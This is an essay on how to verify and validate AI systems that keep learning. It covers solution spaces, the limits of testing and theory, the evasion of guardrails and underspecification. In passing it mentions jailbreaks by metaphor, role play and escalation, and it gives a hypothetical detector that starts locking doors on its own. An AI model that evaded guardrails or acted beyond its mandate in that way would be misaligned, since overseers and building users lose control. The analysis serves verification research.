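# Verifying that a system can learn when its possible solutions are not fixed in advance

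## Verification, solution spaces and systems that learn

Verification means gathering evidence that a system meets its stated requirements. For bridges, pacemakers and flight software, engineers write down what the system must do, test it against each item and keep the results. Validation means gathering evidence that the system meets the need it was built for, in the setting where it is used. Engineers developed both practices for machines whose behaviour stays the same after delivery, but a machine that learns may later behave in ways nobody specified. Passing the original tests does not show that it can learn what it will need to learn, or that it will learn nothing else, and whoever certifies it has to show both.

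Shadab, Kulkarni and Salado, researchers in systems engineering, described the difficulty in their 2021 paper *Shifting Paradigms in Verification and Validation of AI-Enabled Systems*. They attributed part of it to what they called an uncontrolled solution space. A learner's solution space is the set of behaviours it could adopt to do a task. The space is uncontrolled if designers neither listed nor limited those behaviours before the system began to learn. The paper's recurring example, a system that detects security threats, illustrates most of its terms.

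### Needs and requirements

Suppose the owner of an office building installs such a detector so that no intruder can reach the server room unnoticed. That outcome also depends on the guards, the doors and the lighting. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, call this kind of desired outcome a "need". In their scheme, a requirement is narrower because it states only how the system itself must turn inputs into outputs. For example, the detector shall raise an alarm within two seconds when a corridor camera shows a person after hours.

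A problem space is a written model of what somebody wants changed. Needs and requirements belong to different problem spaces, which have different kinds of solution. The detector alone can fulfil the requirements, but satisfying the need also requires the guards, doors and cameras, and everything that passes between all these parts. As engineers work out this larger arrangement, they also get from needs to requirements. For example, once they decide that a guard will respond to alarms, the detector has to produce alarms.

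Kannan and Salado treat verification and validation as ways of building knowledge, and they express the link between them in a logic of knowledge and belief. Let B(θ) stand for an engineer's belief that the system fulfils the requirements θ, and B(N) for the belief that it satisfies the needs N. The requirements are sufficient for the needs if B(θ) entails B(N). They are necessary if the absence of B(θ) entails the absence of B(N). A sound verification test yields evidence that entails B(θ). If the requirements are sufficient, that evidence also entails B(N), so the same test validates the system. If they are necessary but not sufficient, the evidence entails B(θ) but not B(N). For example, if an alarm requirement covers people who walk but not people who crawl, the detector can pass every test while the owner still has no good reason to think the server room is safe.

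Kannan and Salado count a system as verified when the test criteria match the requirements and the engineer's confidence in every assessment reaches a chosen threshold, which can fall short of certainty. They call a system that meets the needs as written "proxy-valid" rather than valid, because the people who wrote those needs may have misdescribed what they wanted. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* makes a similar distinction less formally. Verification proves that the product complies with each "shall" statement, and validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment. Engineers may use tests, analysis, inspection or demonstration for either.

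Learning makes it harder to turn needs into requirements. If the owner needs a detector that will cope with threats nobody has met yet, somebody has to express that need as statements about inputs and outputs, even though the inputs are unknown. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) extends verification to include showing that an adaptive system will still behave as intended as it evolves. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for spacecraft that adapt through software, puts more weight on validation and calls for it to continue as goals and conditions change, since earlier results may no longer describe future behaviour. Both approaches require somebody to judge behaviour that appeared after the last test.

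### Systems that preserve their behaviour

A behaviour-preserving system gives the same outputs for the same inputs throughout its working life. A lift controller is an example, if we ignore wear. Shadab and colleagues spell out the inference that makes testing work for such a system. The system uses a rule P to turn an input I into an output O. Nobody can try every possible I, so the tester picks a test input I<sub>T</sub> that resembles the inputs the system will receive in use, and checks that the resulting output O<sub>T</sub> is close enough to the desired one. The tester then concludes that P will also handle I correctly. This conclusion depends on I<sub>T</sub> being representative, O<sub>T</sub> being correct, and P not changing after the test.

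To test a detector with a fixed program, the tester films people walking the corridor at night, plays the footage to the detector and counts the alarms. If the footage leaves out people in dark clothing, the tester can fix the test by adding footage of them. If an engineer later rewrites the program, everyone knows when the old results stopped applying. But if the detector rewrites its own rule as it works, the results can go out of date without anyone knowing, even if the footage was perfect.

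The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, uses the near-equivalent term "locked model" in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*. A locked model returns the same output each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. In a discussion paper on AI-based medical software, the FDA noted that the products it had cleared up to then typically contained only locked algorithms. It warned that an algorithm that keeps learning after distribution may give a different output for the same inputs than it did when it was cleared.

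Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so for them "the same outputs" has to mean the same probability of each output, given the input. The tester needs more repetitions, but can still infer from tests how likely each output is in use, as long as those probabilities stay fixed.

### Where a learner keeps what it has learned

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training as the process by which a model learns from data, with its weights repeatedly adjusted based on examples. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to suit the model to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Continual fine-tuning repeats this, each time starting from the previous version. Inference is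 the use of a trained model to produce outputs.

Developers also keep test data out of training so they can estimate how well the trained model will perform. Machine-learning engineers often use "validation" to mean comparing and adjusting candidate models before the final test. The FDA calls this "tuning" to distinguish it from validation in the regulatory sense.

Training can produce only rules in the hypothesis class, the set of input-output rules from which a learning algorithm can choose. A simple detector might sound an alarm whenever more than k pixels change between two video frames, and learn only the value of k. Its hypothesis class contains one rule for each k, and an engineer could examine them all in an afternoon. The hypothesis class of a neural network with millions of weights contains a rule for every setting of those weights. The network's designers fixed this class by choosing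 the network, but they have no list of the rules it contains.

A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can learn through changes to its weights or from its context, the text it receives along with a task. Putting three worked examples before a question may improve the answer, but the improvement disappears without the examples. To make it last, developers connect the model to a store of notes that it can read and add to. This is common in agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions to complete a task with little supervision. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes agents whose weights stay frozen while the software around the model stores everything they learn. The agent Reflexion stores reflections, and Voyager stores skills. Other agents update their weights while in use, and *ENGRAM* (2026) describes several methods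 that combine both approaches.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a retained record as learning only if the agent reuses it in a way that shapes its later behavior. For example, a detector that archives its footage has not learned from it until the footage changes the alarms it raises.

The timing of changes to the store also matters to a tester. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) classes one agent, ExpeL, as an offline learner and another, Dynamic Cheatsheet, as an online learner that updates its memory during inference. If nobody changes an offline learner's memory after the learning phase, a tester can examine the agent like any other finished product. This doesn't work for an online learner, because its memory can still change while it is in use.

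So frozen weights do not make a system behaviour-preserving. The model may be locked in the FDA's sense, and it will keep treating identical inputs identically if we count the stored notes as part of its input. But the building's owner bought a whole detector, including its memory, and that detector may set off an alarm for a face at a door in March and not for the same face at the same door in June.

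### Seven kinds of learning

"The system learns" can mean different things. Shadab and colleagues list seven capabilities, any one of which makes a system intelligent in their sense, and illustrate each with the detector.

| What the system learns | The detector's case |
|---|---|
| To perform a function better | It observes more accurately by learning from past observations |
| To handle a larger set of inputs for an existing function | It can observe targets with certain sensor signatures, and learns to observe targets with others |
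| A new function | It could only observe a type of target, and learns to classify targets as well |
| To achieve an existing outcome in a new context | It learned to detect threats inside buildings, and learns to detect them in open areas |
| To achieve an outcome better | It detects threats faster, or with fewer false alarms |
| To achieve a new outcome | Its owners later train it to mitigate threats as well as detect them |
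| To pursue a different outcome of its own choosing | It settles on mitigation as a better outcome than detection, and learns how to bring it about |

The list separates functions, which the system performs by itself, from outcomes, which result from its interaction with its environment. Shadab and colleagues compare a footballer's kick with the player's ability to score. Practice can improve the kick as a movement, but scoring also requires a ball, a goal and a goalkeeper trying to prevent it.

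This division nearly matches the one between requirements and needs, and it shows how each kind of learning affects the documents that state them. When the detector only observes more accurately, the accuracy requirement still applies and the old test still measures the right thing, even if the score has changed. Once the detector starts to classify targets, it performs a function that no requirement covers. A detector that starts mitigating on its own, say by locking doors, also goes beyond the needs, because nobody asked for locked doors and a fire officer might object to them.

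### Skills, learning and two kinds of claim

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. For a learner, the word covers both learned skills, which the system already has, and learning capability, which is its capacity to acquire new ones.

Suppose the detector works well in corridors and the owner opens a car park. A tester can use existing footage to measure the skill the detector has learned in corridors, but not its capability to learn to work in the car park. To test that capability, the tester has to record how the detector performs there at first, let it gain experience, and test it again. A high final score is weak evidence of learning without a low initial score, because the original training data may have included many car parks. Fine-tuning raises the same doubt. *Excess Description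 Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that surfaces a capability already latent in a model from fine-tuning that imparts a new one, and treats the difference as essential to evaluating capabilities.

Claims about capability can also be divided into presence claims, which say that a system has a stated capability, and bound claims, which say that its capability does not exceed a stated limit. "The detector can recognise a person in a dark corridor" is a presence claim. A fair demonstration supports it directly, though a claim about how often the detector succeeds needs many trials. "The detector cannot identify employees by their faces" is a bound claim. One successful identification refutes it, but a hundred failed attempts support it only to the extent that the testers tried hard enough and in the right ways.

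AI developers have faced this difficulty with real products. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. These results do not show that the models have this capability, but they leave the bound claim unproved.

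Both kinds of claim are harder to verify when they are about learning. A month's trial can support the presence claim that the detector can learn to work in a car park within a month. The claim that it will never learn to lock doors is a bound claim, and it covers every sequence of experiences the detector might go through, including those that begin after testing ends. The owner most wants to hear that the detector can learn whatever new threats demand. This looks like a presence claim, but it covers an open-ended set of tasks. Success in the car park is therefore weak evidence that the detector can learn to handle drones, and engineers cannot list every relevant scenario beforehand.

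## Why a fixed list of test scenarios does not cover a learner

Engineers usually don't need a list of every scenario, because the requirements limit what the system must be able to do. Shadab and colleagues call this limited range a structured space, and test scenarios are samples from it. Suppose a detector must spot people in four corridors, by day and by night, walking or running. That makes sixteen combinations, and a tester who films only twelve knows which four are missing.

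Their 2021 paper argues that engineers lose this control once a system learns how to learn. They define this capability, which they call meta-learning, as a system's ability to keep adapting its learning strategies as new tasks come up. Engineers want it because learning each complex skill separately takes a lot of trial and error, which is too slow for a system that has to adapt quickly. In one example, a robot that can jump from a bar learns to jump from any kind of obstacle.

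The robot uses its experience with bars to form a general hypothesis about jumping. When it applies the hypothesis to objects that are not in the requirements, such as walls and crates, it enters a new problem space with its own set of possible solutions. It may do this many times during its life, and its designers cannot control which spaces it will reach. The test scenarios still sample only the space described in the requirements. Shadab and colleagues conclude that a concrete set of scenarios will probably be ineffective for assessing meta-learning.

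The fact that nobody listed a learner's new tasks in advance does not by itself show that a fixed list of test scenarios fails to cover them. Pollsters sample voters without listing every opinion a voter might hold, but they know who counts as a voter. Somebody testing a robot that learns to get past obstacles would have to say which obstacles count, and roughly how often each will turn up, before success on a few of them could support a conclusion about the rest.

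### Models that stop representing the system

Engineers also do much of their testing on stand-ins for the system, such as a mathematical model or prototype. Shadab and colleagues describe these as homomorphic images, meaning that whatever a tester measures on the stand-in corresponds to something in the real system. When engineers change the system, they can update the stand-in too, but a learner also changes on its own. Suppose that in March engineers measured how often a detector spots people at each light level and built a simulator from the results. By June the detector may have learned to look for moving shadows, while the simulator still reproduces its March behavior, so engineers can no longer rely on the simulator's results.

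Making the simulator learn too would add another layer of verification, according to Shadab and colleagues, because somebody would have to verify that it learns in the same way as the detector, and that verification has errors of its own. The errors compound even if the verification activities are independent. For example, if a verification plan relies on ten stand-ins and each independently has a 95% chance of still matching the system, the chance that all ten match is about 60%.

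This problem is less serious for software than for machinery. An exact copy of the detector's program, including the part that learns, will change just as the original does if it receives the same footage and the same random numbers. The tester can therefore always use a copy to stand in for the detector as it is today, but would need next month's footage to find out what the detector will be like next month.

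### Two proposed remedies

Shadab and colleagues suggest defining meta-learning as a need instead of a requirement. Engineers would then validate the detector directly against the outcome its owner wants. If they know the outcomes, they can still write the scenarios in advance. Otherwise the scenarios have to be abstract, such as one in which the system shall "learn whatever it needs to learn in its lifetime". Shadab and colleagues accept that verification no longer applies here, and they leave open how to define learning unknown skills as an outcome.

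It is hard to say what would count as failing a test of learning, because a detector that cannot spot drones in June may still learn to in July. A deadline would help, such as "Within a month of meeting a new kind of intruder, the detector shall miss fewer than one in twenty." A tester can check this for one kind of intruder at a time, but still has to decide which kinds to try.

They also propose identifying and verifying the internal functions that make meta-learning possible. This is the more practical idea, because the functions can stay the same while the learned behaviour changes. In the detector, they might include storing each alarm that a guard marks as false, finding similar cases later, and adjusting the alarm threshold. Engineers can write an ordinary requirement for each function. But the detector can still learn the wrong thing when all these functions work. If a guard marks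 every alarm from the loading bay as false without checking, the detector will learn to ignore the loading bay even though each function meets its requirement.

Shadab and colleagues look to human learning for guidance on which functions matter. They suggest that testers might examine how a system learns several concrete concepts, or how accurately it reasons. They do not know which activities, or how many, would give confidence in meta-learning. They point out that researchers still disagree about how human reasoning works, despite a long history of experiments on people.

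### A learner is still a fixed program

A good objection to most of this is that a learner is itself a fixed function of its input history. Let s be everything the learner has stored and i its current input. At each step it produces an output F(s, i) and a new stored state U(s, i), and neither F nor U ever changes. The starting state and the inputs so far determine s, so the output at step t is G(i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>t</sub>) for a single fixed function G. Random numbers can count as inputs. Even a program that rewrites its own code fits this description, since the code is part of s and the machine that executes it stays the same.

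The simplest example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) is predicting each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. A learning algorithm here is a function from the record of earlier mornings to a prediction. Its predictions may change over the week as the record grows, but the same record always gives the same prediction.

On this view the detector is behaviour-preserving. A face that set off the alarm in March but not in June was the same input only if we ignore everything that happened in between. Testers can again infer how the system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests, provided they sample whole histories instead of single inputs. So learning does not invalidate testing in principle, and Shadab and colleagues overstate their case where they suggest it does. Their worries that a learner may respond differently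 to test inputs, or learn from the tests themselves, become worries about whether the test histories are representative.

There are too many possible input histories to test a learner on all of them. Suppose a system can receive ten possible inputs at each step. A tester can check a fixed rule on all ten in a minute. But a learner's response can depend on its earlier inputs, and there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories of twenty steps. A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years. Twenty steps is also a short history, since a detector in an office building receives that many inputs almost immediately.

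Fixed programs can have enormous input spaces too. Even a small camera can produce far more than 10<sup>20</sup> different images, and testers cope by trying images that resemble those in use. Histories are harder to sample:

- Each test is a whole history, so a year of experience takes a year to test unless the tester can replay recordings faster.
- Replayed recordings do not react. Guards respond to alarms, and their responses show up in later footage, so a detector that raised different alarms would have seen different footage.
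- The system keeps learning after the tests end, so its history in use will usually be longer than any that the tester tried.

Whether a list of scenarios can cover a learner depends largely on how much the learner can store. If two histories leave the system in exactly the same state, it will behave identically from then on, so the tester can cover states instead of histories. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> states, as Pérez-Acle (2026) notes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. If the detector learns only an alarm threshold and stores it in 8 bits, it has 256 states. With ten possible inputs for each, 2,560 tests cover every history of any length, as long as the tester can set the threshold directly. With 100 bits, the tester would need about 10<sup>31</sup> tests, and a language-model agent's notes take up far more than 100 bits.

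### No free lunch

When testers cannot try everything, they have to assume that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. Wolpert, who proved the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, asked what can be said about learning algorithms without such an assumption. A simple version concerns a finite set of possible inputs, each with one of two labels. A learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled inputs, fewer than the total, and guesses the labels of the others. Let L(A, S) be the share of those other inputs that it gets wrong. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, then

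E[L(A, S)] = 1/2 for every algorithm A,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tasted six of them. The other two can be labelled tasty or not in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last. An algorithm that drew the opposite lesson from every bowl would have the same average accuracy across the four.

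The theorem depends on giving every labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, because the six bowls carry no information about the other two. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same criticism. In its example, after 1,000 years of blue skies, equal weights would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

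Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the actual distribution of problems. He does not claim that all problems are equally likely. But he holds that anyone who expects a particular algorithm to do well must justify an assumption about that distribution, and that saying it is not uniform is not enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is on Wolpert to justify assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all.

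An engineer who has to certify a learner need not settle this dispute, because a weaker result does not depend on the weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, if the sample contains at most half of the possible inputs, there is a situation in which the algorithm's expected error exceeds 1/4 while another algorithm makes no errors. So nobody can truthfully certify that a detector will learn what it needs to in all logically possible surroundings.

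Engineers can still give guarantees that rest on stated assumptions. They can choose a hypothesis class and show that the algorithm will come close to the best rule in it, which is the kind of justification that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend. They can also make assumptions about the environment. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses an operational profile, which gives the probability O(x) that the system will meet input x in use. The probability of failure on a random input is then the sum of O(x) over all the inputs that the system gets wrong. Bensalem and colleagues favour statistical guarantees because failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real application seems unlikely. Such a guarantee holds only while the profile is accurate, so engineers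 need a new profile when, for example, the owner opens a car park.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what any general procedure can determine about a learner by reading its code instead of testing it on sampled scenarios. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* in terms of the function φ<sub>x</sub> that a program x computes. Let P be a property that some computable functions have and others lack. Then no algorithm can take an arbitrary program x and always determine, in finite time, whether φ<sub>x</sub> has P.

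The theorem applies to programs written in a language that can express any computation and run with no limit on time or memory. It covers only properties of a program's behaviour. An algorithm can determine, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states, because that is a property of the description.

Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with a program that checks the even numbers from four upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is true. A procedure that could predict, for every program that opens a safe once it solves a puzzle, whether the safe will open could also determine which programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

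Pérez-Acle also shows that some claims are harder to verify than others. If a program opens the safe, anyone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can confirm that it never will. The same is true of the bound claim that the detector will never learn to lock doors. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm either success or failure. The owner's hope that the detector will eventually learn to handle every new threat has the same form. Success with ten threats does not prove that the detector will learn to handle the eleventh, and a detector that has not learned yet may still do so. If the claim included a deadline, missing it would at least prove failure.

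Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. No general algorithm can determine whether a system certified as safe now will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing their behaviour, can have lasting certificates. This conclusion is too strong because, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular function. For example, the detector with 256 possible thresholds keeps learning, but a tester can still check it at every threshold.

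*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves a similar limit for learning. Roughly, the paper calls a hypothesis class learnable if some algorithm, given a reasonable number of examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the class. No algorithm can determine whether this holds for every class that a program can describe. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because for any program Caro can construct a class that is learnable exactly if the program halts. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of learnability, for broad families of classes. Learnability is often easy to determine for an individual class, however. Any class with finitely many rules is learnable in Caro's sense, including the class for any neural network with a fixed design whose weights fit in a computer's memory.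 The difficulty with such a network is determining how many examples it will need.

Verifiers can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem if they allow a program at most T steps, because they can then run it for T steps and see whether it opens the safe. They cannot always find out faster. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that is always right must run for roughly T steps on some programs. Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. These programs were short and random, so the figures do not show how long a tester would have to watch a learning agent.

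Another option is to accept only programs in a form that is easy to check, which means rejecting some safe programs along with the unsafe ones. Some operating systems already do this with extensions to their core. A crude rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried rejecting every program that contained the forbidden operation, even if the program could never reach it. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe complete models with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

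### The proof that NIST announced

On 9 June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to an AI system. The announcement is based on a theorem in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025).

The theorem concerns a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, and a checker C(T, p) that returns 1 only if T is a true statement about those prompts and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. For any such checker, there is a true statement T about the blocked prompts that it cannot confirm, whatever p it is given. Vassilev assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power, and gives a second version for systems with a fixed limit on prompt length.

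Vassilev's proof establishes a good deal less than the announcement claims. The statement it shows to be unprovable is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt, which is a statement about how far x can be compressed. If the checker could confirm this statement for a large n, a short program could search for the proof and print x, and that program would be an algorithm shorter than n that outputs x. The contradiction shows that the checker cannot confirm the statement, but it may still recognise that x is forbidden. In fact, the proof assumes that a program can identify the blocked prompts, because the search goes through them one by one.

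Suppose a company's policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The theorem applies because the policy covers infinitely many prompts, but a one-line filter enforces the policy without mistakes.

Policies about what a prompt means are much harder to enforce. Vassilev describes attackers getting around them with metaphor, role play or gradually escalating requests. These attacks alone are a good reason to expect guardrails to fail. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sensible advice with or without the theorem.

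Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that beyond some level of complexity, there are policy-compliant cases that a fixed verifier cannot certify. This holds for any fixed verifier that never approves a case that breaks the policy, and whose approvals a program could list one after another. Pérez-Acle shows how to build such a case for the rule against opening the safe. The program searches for the verifier's approval of the program's own code, and opens the safe if it finds it. Approving the program would therefore be a mistake, so the verifier never approves it and the program never opens the safe. The program is safe, but the verifier cannot certify it. It is also not much longer than the verifier, needing fewer than 1,000 extra characters in four trials. Such a verifier can still approve many other programs and be right every time,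 but it will fail to approve some safe ones.

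## How different learned solutions pass the same test

Two intruder detectors can pass the same test after learning different rules. Suppose every intruder in the training footage walks upright down a corridor. One detector may learn to sound the alarm for a human shape, and another for any large moving object. Both will do well on test footage from the same corridor, but they will give different results for a person standing still or a moving cleaning trolley.

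Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when many different learned solutions fit the training data and pass the same test. In the oatmeal example, tasting six bowls left four possible rules for the other two. Tasting a seventh bowl as a test eliminates two of those rules, but the two that pass still give different answers for the eighth.

A system may learn one surviving rule rather than another because of factors nobody meant to matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines a program's "random" choices. In training, these choices usually include the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. With a different seed, the same data can produce a different rule with the same score.

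### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much random choices in training matter. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". All 100 copies began with the same BERT weights and used the same training data. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

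On the standard test, which used the same kind of sentences as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. On 72% of the sentence pairs, either every copy was right or every copy was wrong.

A second test targeted models that ignore sentence structure. A model can do well on the standard data by assuming that the first sentence entails the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2%. The worst copy applied the shortcut every time, and even the best was not much more accurate than guessing, which would have scored 50%.

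The copies were fairly consistent on five of the second test's six categories. Their results varied widely on the sixth, in which all the words overlap but are arranged differently and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many different solutions that are equally good for a flexible learner such as a neural network. They propose building in stronger preferences for some kinds of rule over others.

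Small differences in score on the standard test can be mostly noise, so the copy with the highest score may not be the best one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a task of recognising paraphrases. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. The estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution of such sentences was 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the particular sentences in the test. The top 15% of runs on one set of held-out sentences beat the average run by just 0.09 points on another set. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences in quality between runs.

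The copies in McCoy's experiment also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in terms of the loss landscape, an imaginary surface whose height is the model's error at each setting of its weights. Copies that used sentence structure lay in one basin of this surface, and those that relied on word overlap lay in another. This could help a tester sort copies into groups, but the tester would still have to find out which group had learned the better rule.

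### The same effect outside the laboratory

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that the effect seen with BERT's word-overlap shortcut also occurs in practical applications, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. In a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, models that differed only in their random seeds had similar scores on camera types included in the training data, but their scores varied more on a camera type that was not included.

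D'Amour and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average length of an infection. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people at time t is roughly

I(t) ≈ I(0) · exp((β − 1/D) t).

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. For example, a β of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.45 per day with infections lasting 4 days. Both fit the first weeks equally well, so more early case counts would not distinguish them. But if the epidemic runs its course, the model predicts that about 94% of the population will catch the disease with the first pair of values and 73% with the second.

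Verification is awkward when different learned solutions can pass the same test, because engineers usually treat a training procedure as part of the design. If they certify one trained model and then retrain it with the same code and data, they may get a system that passes every old test but fails on a new camera. The certificate therefore has to apply to a particular set of weights, and it will soon stop covering a system that keeps updating them.

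### Whether the system learned to learn

Underspecification can also affect whether a learner can learn anything new. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each task was a hidden list of numbers, w. The model received pairs (x, y), where x was another list of numbers and y was w·x plus some noise, and had to predict y for a new x. Its weights stayed fixed during this, so it had to work out the task from the examples in its context.

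During training, w always came from a fixed list of M tasks, w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>M</sub>. A model could do well by recalling that list. It would compare the examples with each known task and take a weighted average of the tasks, with most of the weight on those that fit:

ŵ = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is proportional to exp(−Σ<sub>j</sub> (y<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>)² / 2σ²).

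Here σ² is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, the model could ignore the list and work out w from the examples alone, using a standard method called ridge regression:

ŵ = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup> X<sup>T</sup>y.

X holds the example inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works for tasks that were not on the list.

When M was small, the trained model behaved like the recall formula and could not solve new tasks. Once M passed a threshold, the model behaved close to ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as possible. The variety of training tasks therefore determined whether the model memorised some tasks or learned how to learn them.

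An ordinary test, which checks the model on held-back examples of the training tasks, would not have revealed this difference. The recall formula is the best possible predictor for tasks drawn from the list, so this test favours the model that cannot learn anything new. Likewise, a detector trained in forty buildings may seem to adapt to each of them within a week when it is only identifying which of the forty it is in. To find out whether it can adapt, the tester has to install it in a forty-first building. For the same reason, benchmarks for learning need tasks that were left out of training.

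Success on new tasks is also limited evidence, because all the new tasks in this experiment had the same form as the old ones and came from the same bell-shaped distribution. A model that passes can learn new linear rules, but it may be unable to learn curved ones.

The ability to learn can also fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label the last picture in a sequence of labeled pictures. A model could copy the label of a similar picture earlier in the sequence, or use the label it had learned in training for that kind of picture. To see which it did, the researchers tested it on sequences where the labels learned in training were no help.

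The model first learned to use new examples in its context. With more training, it lost this ability and relied on memory instead, while its error on the training data kept falling. A developer who watched only that error would have seen steady progress and missed the change. A penalty on large weights seemed to make the ability last longer. Large language models can still learn from their context after training on far more data, so models don't always lose this ability. But a tester who confirms it halfway through training can't assume that the finished model still has it.

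### Describing every good solution

If training can end at any of many good solutions, engineers might try to describe all of them and verify the whole set. Leo Breiman, a statistician, named the multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now define the Rashomon set as

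R(ε) = {f in H : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

H is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the error of rule f on the data, f* is the best rule in H, and ε is how much more error than f* a rule may have and still count as good.

The detector that sounds an alarm when more than k pixels change is simple enough that an engineer can check every rule that does well on the test. Suppose every k from 400 to 900 does almost as well on the test footage as the best value, which gives 501 good rules. If a crawling intruder changes 600 pixels, 200 of these rules raise the alarm and 301 do not. Doing well on the footage therefore does not determine whether a rule catches the intruder, and the engineer should film somebody crawling. If all 501 rules had raised the alarm, it would not matter which one training picked.

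*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) did this for a more useful class, decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and give an answer at the end of each branch. The method lists every tree whose score, including a penalty for complexity, is close enough to the best. It discards whole groups of trees once it can prove that none is good enough, so it doesn't have to check them one at a time. With the full list, the researchers could see, for example, how much a feature's importance varied among good trees.

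Even with ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, and at most four on any path, there are about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible trees. A neural network has far more possible settings. The BERT model that McCoy fine-tuned has about 110 million weights, which at 32 bits each gives 2 to the power of 3.5 billion settings. Many of these compute the same rule, but nobody has a practical way to list the distinct rules or to discard most of them in bulk.

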